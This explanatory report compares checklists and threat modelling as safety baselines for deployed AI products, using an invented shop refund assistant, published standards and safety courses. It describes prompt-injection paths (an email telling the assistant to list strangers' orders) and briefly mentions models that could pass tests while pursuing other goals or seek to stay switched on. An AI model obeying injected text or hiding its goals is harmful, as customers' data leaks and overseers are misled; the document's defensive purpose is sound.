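# Minimum safety for deployed AI products: checklists and threat modelling

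## What is a minimum safety level for an AI product?

A minimum safety level, or *baseline*, is the smallest set of safety measures that a product must have before and after its release. An AI product is software in which a trained model does a substantial part of the work. Its baseline may contain technical measures, such as a limit on how much money the software can move, and organisational ones, such as a plan for how staff respond when something goes wrong. Standards bodies and governments publish baselines, and a company can write its own.

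A team about to release a product must determine this minimum amount of work. It can use a *checklist*, a fixed list of items to confirm that someone wrote before looking at the product. Or it can do *threat modelling*, which means using a description of the specific system to work out what can go wrong, how bad it would be, and what to do about it.

People use "safety" to mean different things. In *AI Safety Part I*, a lecture for a Stanford course, Stamos (2026) applies "AI safety" to all efforts to prevent AI from causing harm, whether through misaligned goals, misuse, accidents or effects on society at large. "AI security" is narrower and concerns protection against attackers. Some baselines cover only security, such as ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard. A security baseline may have no item for harm that occurs without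 an attack, such as a chatbot telling a patient the wrong dose.

### More than a model

A safe model is not enough to make an AI product safe, because the model is only one part of the product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as trained parameters (the numbers that training sets) plus the architecture that determines how to compute with them. A system is one or more models, an interface through which inputs arrive and outputs leave, and the configuration that connects these parts. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction, requiring a model to have further components, such as a user interface, before it becomes a system. The European Commission applies this to AI agents, which are programs in which a model chooses actions and takes them through other software. An agent typically contains a model and counts as a system, since it usually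 has an interface.

Sun and colleagues also sorted the parts of a typical language-model product into model and non-model components. They counted the parameters as part of the model, but not the *system prompt* (standing instructions that the model receives with each user's message) or the database from which the product retrieves documents. Filters that screen inputs and outputs can be either, depending on whether they contain trained parameters.

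The distinction between a model and the product built on it determines what a safety test covers. If a company tests its bare model thoroughly and a customer then adds a prompt, a database and a connection to a bank account, nobody has tested the product the public will use. Sun and colleagues note that a model can pass rigorous assessments while the system around it still behaves in ways that do not fit the model's intended performance. They cite the AlienChat case in China, in which a chat application's developers were convicted of producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components had elicited the behaviour.

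A system can also be safer than its model. *From Models to Systems*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, borrows the engineer Geoff Hulten's example of a smart toaster whose model decides how long to toast the bread. Sooner or later the model will pick a time long enough to start a fire, and more training data makes this rarer but can't rule it out. A thermal fuse, a cheap part that cuts the power when the toaster overheats, prevents the fire whatever the model does, though the toast may still burn. The chapter generally advises treating every model as an unreliable function and having other parts of the system make up for its mistakes. Those parts include people, but the chapter warns that people are generally poor at monitoring automated systems and may be unable to check a prediction even if they try.

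### A shop's support assistant

As an invented but ordinary example, an online shop wants an assistant that answers customers' questions from its help pages, reads their emails and order records, and issues refunds. The shop rents the model from an AI company and builds the rest. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) describes shopping agents that businesses already run on Anthropic's models. Those agents have much the same parts as the shop's assistant: a model working in a loop, a prompt, and *tools*, which are functions the model can ask other software to run.

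A single enquiry passes through the shop's assistant like this:

1. A customer types into the chat window on the shop's site or sends an email to the support address.
2. A program on the shop's server, which engineers call the *harness*, searches the help pages for passages that bear on the question. It also fetches the customer's order record, with name, address, items, price and delivery status.
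3. The harness joins the system prompt, the customer's message, the help passages and the order record into one long text and sends it to the AI company's servers, where the model runs.
4. The model returns either an answer for the customer or a request to use a tool, for instance to refund £32 on a given order.
5. The harness carries out the request. For a refund it calls the shop's payment service, which returns the money to the card, and the harness then reports the result to the model.
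6. The customer receives the answer, and the harness writes the messages and tool requests to a log. Difficult conversations go to the support staff, who can read the same records and issue refunds themselves.

In the shop's first design, refunds go out without an employee's approval. The model produces text, and the harness acts on that text to issue refunds. The model receives the customer's email in the same text as the shop's instructions. A *trust boundary* is a place where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and the email crosses one when it is added to the shop's instructions.

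The AI company and the shop each control some of these parts. ETSI calls a company that creates or adapts a model or system a *developer*, and one that puts it into use and maintains it an *operator*. Here the AI company is the developer of the model. The shop is the operator, and it is also a developer because it has built a new system around the rented model. It can rewrite the prompt, correct a help page, take away the refund tool or change what the staff see, but it cannot change the model's parameters and may learn little about how the AI company trained them. To help with this, ETSI's standard requires a developer that finds a security threat it cannot resolve to tell the operators, so that they can include it in their own threat models. The operators must then tell the users.

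The standard uses a separate term, *data custodian*, for whoever controls permissions over the data and its integrity. At the shop, that might be the person in charge of the order database. So even within one firm, several people can be responsible for different parts of the product. Shazal and Koen describe large retailers where the pricing team owns the promotion tools and the customer-care team owns the tools for orders and returns, but both teams write instructions for the same model. A change by one team can alter how the assistant handles the other team's work.

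### Hazards, threats and controls

Safety engineers start by identifying the losses they want to avoid. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for one method of hazard analysis, defines a *loss* as the loss of anything stakeholders value, such as life, property or sensitive information. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. In the handbook's example of a nuclear plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, because engineers can control that but not the wind or, usually, the location of the nearest city. A hazard must also be a state that engineers want to prevent. "Aircraft in flight" does not qualify, even though it can end in a loss, because aircraft are built to fly.

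For the support assistant, one hazard is that it shows a customer somebody else's order record. This is unsafe whether the cause is a bug in the search, a model that mixed up two order numbers, or a deliberate trick. The narrower term *threat* means a way someone could deliberately make the system cause harm. For example, a stranger might send an email containing a line that tells the assistant to list the last ten orders. Text like this, which makes a model follow someone else's instructions, is called *prompt injection*. The same hazard can result from a threat or an accident, so a team that looks only for attackers will miss the accidental causes.

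The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that models attack and defence. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* is broader and addresses anyone concerned about the privacy, safety or security of their system. The broader definition is more useful for a product that can do damage with nobody attacking it. In the Manifesto, the work consists of answering four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, how the team will respond, and whether the result is good enough. The written result is a *threat model*. For the shop, it might contain the sentence "a customer's email can carry instructions to the refund tool", with an estimate of the damage and a decision about what to do. A checklist item is a statement to be marked yes or no, such as "the operator logs system and user actions".

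A *control* is a measure that prevents, limits or detects a failure, such as the toaster's fuse. Another example is *least privilege*, which means giving a component only the access its task needs. ETSI requires developers and operators to grant an AI system permissions on other systems only as its function requires. The shop could let the assistant read the order record of the customer it is talking to and no others. NIST defines *residual risk* as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". With access limited this way, the assistant could still disclose an order to someone who has stolen the customer's password.

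The word "baseline" has more than one use. NIST's entry for *control baseline* gives several senses, including a predefined set of controls for a group of organisations and a starting point for tailoring. Ross and Pillitteri's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* provides three security baselines for US federal systems, one each for systems where a failure would have low, moderate or high impact, and a privacy baseline for all of them. On this view, the minimum depends on the stakes and the organisation then adjusts it, so adopting the list is only the start of a company's safety work.

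### Three claims that sound alike

If the shop releases its assistant and a journalist asks whether it is safe, the shop might give any of three answers, which listeners easily confuse.

When the shop says it did the required things, it is making a claim about its conduct. It can support that claim with records showing that it tested the assistant before release, keeps logs and has a plan for incidents. An outsider can check all of this without knowing how often the assistant makes a mistake.

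"The risk is acceptable" is a judgement about the risk that remains after controls are in place, and it needs an estimate. Suppose the assistant issues 10,000 refunds a month, the team believes that one in 2,000 goes to somebody with no right to it, and the average refund is £30. The expected loss is 10,000 × 1/2,000 × £30, or £150 a month. A manager may well accept that, though another shop with the same figures could refuse. ETSI allows for this difference because operators choose controls with regard to cost and their own tolerance for risk. It also warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls. It also matters who accepts the risk. The shop can fairly accept a loss of its own £150, but it is less clear that it can accept, on a customer's behalf, the risk that her address reaches a stranger.

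A *guarantee* is a claim that a stated failure cannot occur, or occurs no more often than a stated rate, under stated assumptions. It needs an argument based on how the system works. In the design that Shazal and Koen recommend, the shopping agent fills a basket and shows a button, which the customer presses. The interface that the agent calls has no function for charging a card, so the agent cannot charge anyone through it, however badly the model behaves, provided that the code is correct and the agent has no other route to the payment system. Telling the model in the prompt never to charge a card would give no such assurance, because such a rule, they write, is "one injection or one bad sample away from being skipped".

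A guarantee of this sort is strong but narrow, since the same agent may still put the wrong shoes in the basket. Guarantees about rates are weaker because they depend more on assumptions. For example, a rate of one wrong refund in 2,000, measured on last year's emails, holds only while customers keep writing similar emails.

None of the three claims implies the others. The shop can do everything that a standard requires and still run a risk that most people would reject. It can also make one failure impossible while neglecting the required paperwork. Customers are misled when a company has evidence that it followed a standard and they take this as a guarantee that a failure can't happen.

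### A list or a threat model?

Checklists are more useful than their reputation suggests. They cost little, and a small company with no security specialist can start using one today. It will find precautions it would not have thought of, because the list draws on accidents other people have had. Because the list is the same for everyone, a buyer can also put identical questions to two suppliers and compare the answers. The drawback is that the people who wrote the list had never seen the product, so a general list may not cover refunds, for example.

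The GDS Way's *Threat modelling*, guidance for digital teams in the British government, recommends threat modelling for finding threats that are unique to a service and for directing effort at those that matter most. It takes time and skill. The UK government's *Performing threat modelling* calls it a highly technical activity for cyber security specialists, with input from the delivery team. DfE's *Performing threat modelling*, from the Department for Education in England, recommends a workshop with developers, architects and the senior owner of the service, led by someone such as a security architect or a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems to find their weaknesses). Many companies releasing an AI product employ no one with that kind of security expertise.

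Advocates reply that this overstates the effort involved. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling Quick Start Guide* says that anyone who simply asks the four questions is already threat modelling. Adam Shostack, whose firm published the guide, wrote the Manifesto with fourteen other specialists. UCF's *Threat Modeling* course notes list one of its values as a culture of finding and fixing design issues over "checkbox compliance".

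Part of this disagreement is about what "threat modelling" means. The officials have in mind a workshop full of specialists, while Shostack means a conversation that the shop's two engineers could have this afternoon. Cost is a sound objection to the workshop but a weak one to the conversation. It would take experiments to learn how much people find in such a conversation when none of them has done it before. A team also doesn't always have to choose between a checklist and threat modelling. ETSI's standard is a checklist, and one of its mandatory items is that developers and operators analyse the threats to their own systems and address any new security risks when they add or change a setting.

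## What do safety courses teach about preparing an AI product for release?

Some AI safety courses end with an essay or a discussion. Others have students prepare the documents a company would need before deciding whether to release a product, such as a threat model, test results and a recommendation. The second kind is more useful to the shop with the support assistant, because the shop has to make that decision itself.

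### A sixty-day course that ends in a decision

The AI Safety Lab, an online track of 60 daily lessons, focuses on deciding whether to release a product. Its website names no author or organisation, so a reader can't check whether the writer has ever released one. The introduction, *How to Use This Track*, says the lessons draw on academic papers, AI companies' own publications, NIST and the EU. Students need basic Python but don't train models.

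Threat modelling comes on the third day and takes about 75 minutes. In *Threat-Modeling a Deployment*, students pick one real product, such as a customer-support assistant, and list the assets that need protecting: users, the public, private data and the organisation's reputation. They then write down six to ten ways things could go wrong, which must include misuse, accidents and effects on society. These failures may come from hostile users, the model itself or instructions hidden in retrieved text. Students rank them by likelihood times impact and write down what would detect the worst one.

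Two of the Threat Modeling Manifesto's four questions get little attention that day. Students don't draw the system, and they don't yet decide how to respond to what they find. The missing drawing matters more, because without one a student could easily write "the assistant issues a wrong refund" without noticing that a customer's email crosses a trust boundary on its way to the model.

In the following weeks students write a content policy, a plan for *red teaming* (testing a system by trying to make it fail) and an evaluation that counts both harmful answers and needless refusals. In the last week they decide what "safe enough" means and, on Day 56, write it down as a pass mark. The next day, in the lesson *Assembling the Program*, they make all three documents refer to that mark. For the shop, it might be the highest rate of wrong refunds it will accept in testing. According to the lesson,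 the most common failure at this stage is for the three documents to use different standards.

On Day 58, in *Risk, Alignment & Governance Sections*, students also decide which findings would block a release before they look at their assembled results. The stated reason is that teams who choose the rule afterwards talk themselves into shipping. This is good advice, but it comes late, because students build their evaluation and its scorecard in the fourth week, eight weeks before they set the rule, and may well know by then how their product scored. A company copying the method should set the rule before its first test.

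The decision goes into a one-page brief that a review board should be able to read in three minutes. *The One-Page Exec Brief* prescribes five parts: what the company wants to release, the three main risks and the residual level of each, the evidence (including what nobody tested), a verdict, and any conditions. The verdict is "go", "no-go" or "go with conditions". A condition might be that the company withdraws the product if prompt injection succeeds too often.

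By Day 60 the student has nine documents, which *Track Complete* presents mainly as material for job interviews. In the closing exercise the student also plays the sceptical board, and nobody else has to read the work. This is a weakness in a course about defending a decision to others.

### What university students hand in

In Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning in Production* (2026), the course behind the textbook with the smart toaster, teams of three to six students build a film recommendation service and keep it running under fairly realistic conditions, with a million active users. Staff grade each part pass or fail against published requirements, which in effect form a checklist, and for some parts the students must also explain their solution aloud.

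*Planning for Mistakes* (Kaestner and Vasilescu, 2025) teaches students in this course to start a risk analysis by listing everyone with a stake in the product, what each of them values, and how they could lose it. The students then write a requirement that would prevent each loss and look for reasons the product might violate it. These are the first steps of STPA, the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. Kaestner and Vasilescu call this "structured brainstorming". They also teach ways to design for mistakes, such as automating only actions that people can undo. For example, the shop could hold each refund for a day so that staff can cancel it.

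*Safety*, another lecture from the Carnegie Mellon University course, gives an example of why the list of people should be long. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, who uses a wheelchair, wrote that a delivery robot had trapped her on a street in Pittsburgh, days after the robots began running on their own. A team that considered only customers and attackers would have missed her, because she was neither. The lecture also covers safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

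George Washington University's one-day session, *Securing AI Systems*, starts from the attacker instead. Participants draw the application, mark its trust boundaries and fill in a card for a threat. They practise on an invented research assistant that reads uploaded papers, one of which may contain hidden instructions. For the shop's assistant, a card might read:

- **Component:** the program that joins emails to the shop's instructions
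- **Assumption:** emails contain only questions and complaints
- **Attacker's capability:** anyone can write to the support address
- **Attack path:** a line in an email tells the assistant to list recent orders
- **Impact:** strangers' names and addresses leak

In the afternoon, participants attack a test application and then redesign its defences. The session distinguishes guardrails, such as prompting the model to behave, from containment, which changes what the model can see or do. Every discussion of a defence ends with the risk that remains, so that participants don't leave overconfident.

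Other courses assign less work that a release team could use. Stamos's Stanford course, CS 152, concentrates on people who use AI to harm others, and its first assignment is a set of slides and a video about a type of abuse. The *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, which accompanies a textbook, has eight weeks of reading and discussion, followed by a four-week project on any related topic. Participants earn a certificate by attending the first part and submitting something from the project, which can be a short report or a critique of a claim they disagree with. They learn about safety engineering and risk management but can finish the course without examining a product.

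Adam Shostack's *Threat Modeling AI Systems* is a two-day, in-person course for security professionals who already know the four questions. They study data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from), prompt injection and model theft, and practise leading the conversation between security engineers and data scientists. The course teaches principles rather than particular models or tools, which go out of date quickly. It currently has no open dates, but an organisation with enough people can book it privately. The free online introduction to the four questions, which takes less than an hour, is more realistic for the shop's two engineers.

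### Two meanings of "threat model"

In courses on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, "threat model" usually has a different meaning. MAIA's *Week 4*, "Threat Models", from a reading group run by MIT's alignment group, covers what could go wrong with AI at a large scale. It begins with the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that a highly capable system need not have good values, and *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different goals lead to the same dangerous subgoals, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. Participants then study scenarios that include AI-assisted bioterrorism, cyberwarfare, and a gradual loss of human control over society.

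A threat model in this sense explains how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, why that outcome is plausible, and what would have to happen first. It doesn't need a diagram of a particular product or a list of controls. Participants in MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) group don't write one, since the group sets no work outside its weekly meetings.

Two people who have studied threat models can therefore have almost no skills in common. If the shop hires a graduate of the reading group and asks for a threat model of the refund assistant, it should explain what it wants.

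Teachers also disagree about how much catastrophic scenarios matter for ordinary products. The Carnegie Mellon lecturers teach that existential risk from AI, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, is not a real concern for the products they cover. The AI Safety Lab spends three weeks or more on alignment and has students add a note to their documents saying that tests find only the problems they check for, and that a capable model could pass them while pursuing a different goal. This warning is useful to the shop even if it never worries about catastrophe, because passing every test shows only that the product handled the emails the shop thought to test.

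### When to bring in a list

The product-focused courses agree that students should examine the whole application rather than the model alone, expect it to fail, and ask what would limit the damage. The courses also use lists, but at different points in the work.

Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, put a checklist first. Their training framework is for engineers, ethics reviewers, policymakers and students, and the checklist groups questions under seven requirements from a European Commission expert group, among them privacy, fairness and human oversight. Its only job is to get people past the "where to begin" problem. Prégent and Grinbaum left it incomplete on purpose and expect users to add questions of their own. Learners then work through four tasks:

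1. They identify the most serious issues in a described project.
2. They match each issue to one of the seven requirements and explain the connection.
3. They choose measures from a long catalogue, usually no more than eight.
4. They look for measures that conflict, such as logs that help an investigator but expose private data.

In one exercise, a self-driving taxi stops at a hospital entrance in the rain and blocks an ambulance for two minutes, until a remote operator moves it. Learners must decide what to change about the taxi and the service around it, and they can select at most eight measures. The limit makes them choose between measures, whereas an ordinary checklist would let them accept everything.

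At George Washington University, participants describe a threat in their own words before matching it to a category in the OWASP LLM Top 10, a list of common security risks in applications built on language models. This gives them a shared name for what they have found.

On the third day of the AI Safety Lab, students use a list of three types of risk as prompts. In the eleventh week, in *Compliance as Evidence*, they compare a product with a list of legal requirements. They mark which requirements they could prove the product meets, then give each gap an owner, a deadline and a document that would close it. The lesson calls this gap list a "cousin" of the threat model that covers obligations instead of attacks.

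Prégent and Grinbaum's trial sessions offer some support for starting with a list. Computer scientists sometimes focused on one technical problem and neglected the rest. Lawyers went quickly to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with robustness. The shop's two engineers would probably overlook the same problems, and a list written by other people could prompt them to check customers' privacy. But reviewers also sometimes picked dozens of urgent measures, and a longer list would have made that worse. These are informal observations by the people who ran the sessions, so they are a reason to try a list first but aren't conclusive.

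### Do graduates release safer products?

Nobody has shown that any of these courses helps people design better AI products. Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven trial sessions with 432 participants, 250 of them engineering students at one event in France. They used the sessions to improve the materials and didn't measure what anyone learned. They leave the question of whether the training later helps people design better systems to future work. Carnegie Mellon University is studying its students' assignments, but these are not released products.

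Support for responsible-AI training is stronger than the evidence that it works. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies handle responsible AI, cites 14 works that call for more responsible-AI teaching in AI courses and 15 that stress training inside companies. These are recommendations, which may be sensible even if nobody has tested them.

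In *Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) studied whether teaching changes the threat models students write by grading work from three runs of a software engineering course at Purdue University. In the first two runs, students learned STRIDE, a method that sorts threats into six categories, such as tampering with data, and mostly found threats to single components. Students in the third run also had a lecture on systems thinking, which deals with how parts interact, and they also found threats to the whole system.

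The lecture may have led to the broader answers, but in the same term the instructor also gave students software that suggested threats automatically and asked for fuller reasons in the assignment. Either change could have broadened the answers. The study also graded documents, and a better document doesn't always lead to a safer product.

The closest evidence about real releases comes from a course for university teachers. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 87 educators who learned to write prompts and evaluate AI answers and then built 214 chatbots, 36 of which reached end users. The researchers analysed the chatbots' instructions and more than 17,000 messages, including the builders' tests and later conversations with users.

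The builders tested little beyond routine use. They repeatedly tested and refined only 14% of the chatbots, and their tests left out 74% of the adversarial use that later came from end users. All 187 sets of instructions that educators had written themselves described what the chatbot should do, but only 1.6% mentioned confidentiality. The study shows that people can complete training in evaluating AI and still release a chatbot without trying to break it. It has no comparison group of untrained educators, so it can't show whether the course helped.

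The course's template, which had a blank or a ready-made line for each part of the instructions, had a mixed effect. Nearly 90% of the chatbots had a role, some context and a sequence of steps, but only 31% had worked examples, which the course taught but the template left out. Half the chatbots had no prohibitions written by the educator, and Xiao and colleagues found that most of these kept the template's stock wording unchanged. For a company writing its own release form, an open question about what the product must never do is probably safer than a ready-made sentence, which people can leave in place without answering the question themselves.

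## What do published baselines require?

Published baselines contain three kinds of list. A list of risks names what can go wrong, such as prompt injection. A list of controls names measures to build into the product, such as a limit on refunds. A list of processes names work for the company's staff, such as rehearsing the response to an incident. A team can read a whole list of risks without acting on any of them, and it can carry out every process on a list and still make bad decisions. Controls are easier to check, but a control is only useful if the product has the risk it addresses.

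The European standard from ETSI combines controls with processes. It applies to almost any AI product on the market, so a cautious buyer could ask even a small company to meet it.

### Thirteen principles, 72 provisions

ETSI first published the text as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standard of their own. It covers systems that incorporate deep neural networks, including generative AI, but was not designed for academics who build systems only for research. Its 13 principles follow a product's life through five phases:

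- Secure design (principles 1 to 4): train staff about AI threats, design for security as well as performance, evaluate threats and manage risks, and keep people responsible for the system.
- Secure development (5 to 9): track and protect assets, secure the infrastructure, secure the supply chain, document data, models and prompts, and test.
- Secure deployment (10): inform and support users and other people affected.
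- Secure maintenance (11 and 12): provide security updates and monitor the system's behaviour.
- Secure end of life (13): dispose of data and models properly.

These principles contain 72 numbered provisions. Of these, 49 contain a "shall", which marks a requirement that a company has to meet before it can claim to conform. The other 23 contain only a "should", which marks a recommendation that a company can decline and still conform.

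ETSI tends to require things an auditor can find on file and only recommend the continuing work that makes them useful. It requires operators to log what the system and its users do but only recommends analysing the logs, so an operator that never reads its logs still conforms. It requires developers and operators to test for security but only recommends using independent testers. Four of the five provisions on human responsibility are also recommendations, including the one on building in the means for human oversight.

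A much more demanding requirement is that developers and operators ensure their systems are designed to withstand attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. A language model can't meet this requirement alone, because attackers keep finding text that misleads it, but a whole product might if the parts around the model limit what it can do when misled.

### Who owes what

ETSI assigns most duties to developers, operators or both. Developers document where public training data came from, keep an audit trail of the design and supply security updates where possible. They also publish cryptographic hashes, which let recipients check that a model file is genuine. Operators test before deployment, keep logs and tell users how the system uses their data. Developers and operators both analyse threats, write incident plans and publish a policy for reporting security weaknesses. Data custodians make sure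 that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data.

Users' only duty, which they share with the other groups, is to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access. A fifth group, "affected entities", includes people who may never interact with the system. The only provision about them recommends that developers and operators support them during and after a cyber security incident. The wheelchair user trapped by a delivery robot in Pittsburgh would belong to this group, but the provision would not have helped her because nobody had attacked the robot.

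The shop is both operator and developer, so it has the duties of both, except those that concern training the rented model. No provision exempts small firms.

### What the shop would have to do

The shop could start with the inventory of assets. ETSI requires the inventory to show how the assets connect, so it would include the model and its version, the system prompt, the help pages, the order database, the refund tool, the keys to the payment service and the logs. Two engineers could probably write it in an afternoon, and it would give them most of what they need to diagram the system for a threat model.

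Permissions need more thought, because the shop has to limit the assistant's access to what its function requires and also assess the risk of each permission it grants. Somebody would have to justify letting the assistant issue refunds without an employee's approval, and would probably set a maximum amount. The shop also has to manage the risk from functions it doesn't need. If the rented model can read images but customers only send text, blocking images is the simplest answer.

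The duties about suppliers are harder for a small firm to meet. The shop has to carry out due diligence on the AI company and assess the risks of using its model. Developers and operators also "shall re-run evaluations on released models" that they intend to use, but ETSI doesn't specify which evaluations. The shop can't repeat everything the AI company did, though it could run a fixed set of customer emails through each new version. It also has to tell customers before it updates the model, which is difficult if the supplier changes the model without warning. Versioned access would solve this, but ETSI only recommends that developers provide it.

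The shop has to test the assistant before release, with the AI company's support. The ETSI standard sets no number of tests, list of attacks or pass mark, so testing with twenty emails and testing for a month could both meet the requirement. ETSI leaves implementation examples and methods for assessing conformity to two companion documents.

The shop also needs an incident management plan and a recovery plan, and it has to test both. For example, it could rehearse a Saturday when the assistant starts refunding everyone who asks. Staff would need to know who can switch off the refund tool, who calls the payment service, and where to find last week's system prompt. ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state", and the shop can't do that if each change overwrites the old prompt.

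The shop must give customers an accessible explanation of where their data goes, including whether employees read it, and guidance on the assistant's limits and likely failures. If the shop retires the assistant, it must securely delete the relevant data and settings.

None of this replaces the mandatory analysis of threats in provision 5.1.3-1, and a company that completes every other item but skips it does not conform. The same provision adds that threat modelling should include regular reviews and cover attacks specific to AI, and it gives three examples:

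- data poisoning;
- model inversion, which uses a model's answers to infer private training data;
- membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in the training data.

All three examples concern training data, but the shop doesn't train any models. The attack it should worry about most is prompt injection, which ETSI mentions in the introduction but not in any of the 72 provisions. A team that considered only the three examples would spend its time on the wrong attacks.

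Provision 5.1.3-4 warns that risk remains despite controls and recommends continuous monitoring. Because each operator sets its own tolerance for risk, two operators can conform to the standard with quite different levels of protection.

### Singapore's tests

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the detailed advice on testing that the European standard lacks. It draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies took part in testing real applications. In its first step, which resembles a small threat model, a team lists the ways people will use the product, checks which of five common risks apply to each, and decides which risks are serious enough to test thoroughly.

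CREX, a startup whose software reports hotels' carbon emissions, followed this step. It listed wrong figures as its first risk, because clients and auditors rely on its reports. It also identified leaks of customers' data and people who might try to make the system report zero emissions.

For the shop, tests of the five risks might look like this:

- Hallucination and inaccuracy: ask about returns and compare each answer with one that staff have approved. Also ask questions outside the shop's business, which the assistant should decline.
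- Bias in decision making: compare decisions across groups of customers, then send the same complaint twice with only the customer's name changed.
- Undesirable content: try to obtain abusive or illegal content, and count how often the assistant refuses harmless requests.
- Data leakage: try to obtain another customer's address or the system prompt.
- Vulnerability to adversarial prompts: put hostile instructions in the chat, and hide others in documents that the assistant retrieves.

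IMDA recommends testing the finished product first and then its parts, such as search or filters. The parts are worth testing even when the answers are good, because an assistant can retrieve the wrong page and still answer correctly.

For long answers, the kit suggests splitting the text into separate claims. Suppose the assistant makes five claims about returning headphones, four of them correct, and the approved answer contains eight claims. The assistant's precision is 4/5 (80%) and its completeness is 4/8 (50%). Errors and omissions need different fixes. The wrong claim could cost a customer money, while a customer can ask about anything missing.

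IMDA recommends public test sets for some risks but none for bias in decisions or data leakage, because those risks depend too much on the product. In one of its case studies, the testing company Advai tested CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service for checking suspected scams. Advai used 300 samples from one public set, 100 from another, and 386 human-written prompts tailored to the service. It found the tailored tests essential for uncovering weaknesses specific to CheckMate, although the case study doesn't report how many weaknesses Advai found with each set.

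As good practice, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to find common faults but far too few for rare ones. If a failure occurs independently at rate *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tests is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one refund in 2,000 is wrong, 200 tests have about a 10% chance of showing a wrong refund. The shop would need roughly 6,000 tests for a 95% chance.

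In a footnote to the kit, IMDA estimates that roughly 10,000 prompts would detect a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence, which is too optimistic. By the formula above, 10,000 prompts give a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure, and a 99.99% chance would take about 92,000 prompts.

### Does Singapore set a pass mark?

IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a medical application needs greater accuracy than a general enquiry service. Each organisation sets its own pass mark before testing. It can compare the product with the people who did the job before, with similar products, with the underlying model or with the product's previous version. For the most serious failures, such as illegal content or answers about self-harm, IMDA recommends a "hard-gate", which requires the organisation to fix the product and test it again after a single failure in the benchmark.

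Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default pass mark of 95% safe responses. An application tested on all 1,600 of its prompts could therefore give 80 unsafe answers and still pass. For this reason, Litmus treats the most serious failures separately, and even one requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

Like the AI Safety Lab, IMDA wants teams to fix the mark in advance, but it lets them relax it afterwards if the failures prove minor and they document the evidence. That is reasonable for a company with an independent reviewer. The shop has nobody to challenge its reasons, so it would do better to only tighten the mark.

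Version 1.0 covers applications that generate text and leaves AI agents to future editions, which is the bigger gap for the shop. Its tests can show whether the assistant explains the refund policy correctly, but they are much less useful for checking whether it sends the money to the right person.

### OWASP's risks and requirements

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit known for its lists of the ten worst security risks in various kinds of software. The 2026 list for applications built on language models appeared in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order:

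1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
10. improper output handling

Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, means the model has more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. Unbounded consumption means users or attackers can run the model without limit, which can leave the owner with a ruinous bill.

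OWASP (2026) checked its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents, and the two did not always agree. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the list on incident numbers alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach the public record. This may well be true, but the count would also be low if the experts overrated the danger. Misinformation ranks only seventh, although it is one of the most frequent problems in the incident data. The shop shouldn't use OWASP's ranking as its own list of priorities, because its assistant will probably give wrong answers far more often than anyone attacks it.

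OWASP's advice is more useful than its ranking. It tells builders to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit in advance what the model can do and where its output can go. To reduce excessive agency, it recommends giving the model fewer tools, with fewer functions and narrower permissions. To reduce misinformation, it recommends basing answers on authoritative, current sources and checking claims before the system acts on them.

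OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard* gives teams that want controls instead of risks 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters. A typical one is "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." An engineer can answer that with a yes or a no, which isn't true of a provision about withstanding attacks.

Each requirement belongs to one of three levels. Level 1 is for every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 is for products that face customers or handle personal data, and level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. The shop's assistant faces customers and reads their addresses, so its minimum is level 2, even though the description of level 1 uses the word "baseline". OWASP says the standard contains no method for assessing risk, so the shop would still need another way to find out which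 failures matter most.

OWASP's *General controls*, part of a separate guide called the AI Exchange, lists processes for a company starting out, which include informing its board when necessary, assigning responsibilities, identifying the laws that apply and surveying the AI it already uses. The guide also covers unwanted bias and whether a project needs AI at all. The shop might find that a web form with a fixed rule is enough for refunds under £20.

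### NIST's framework and its drafts

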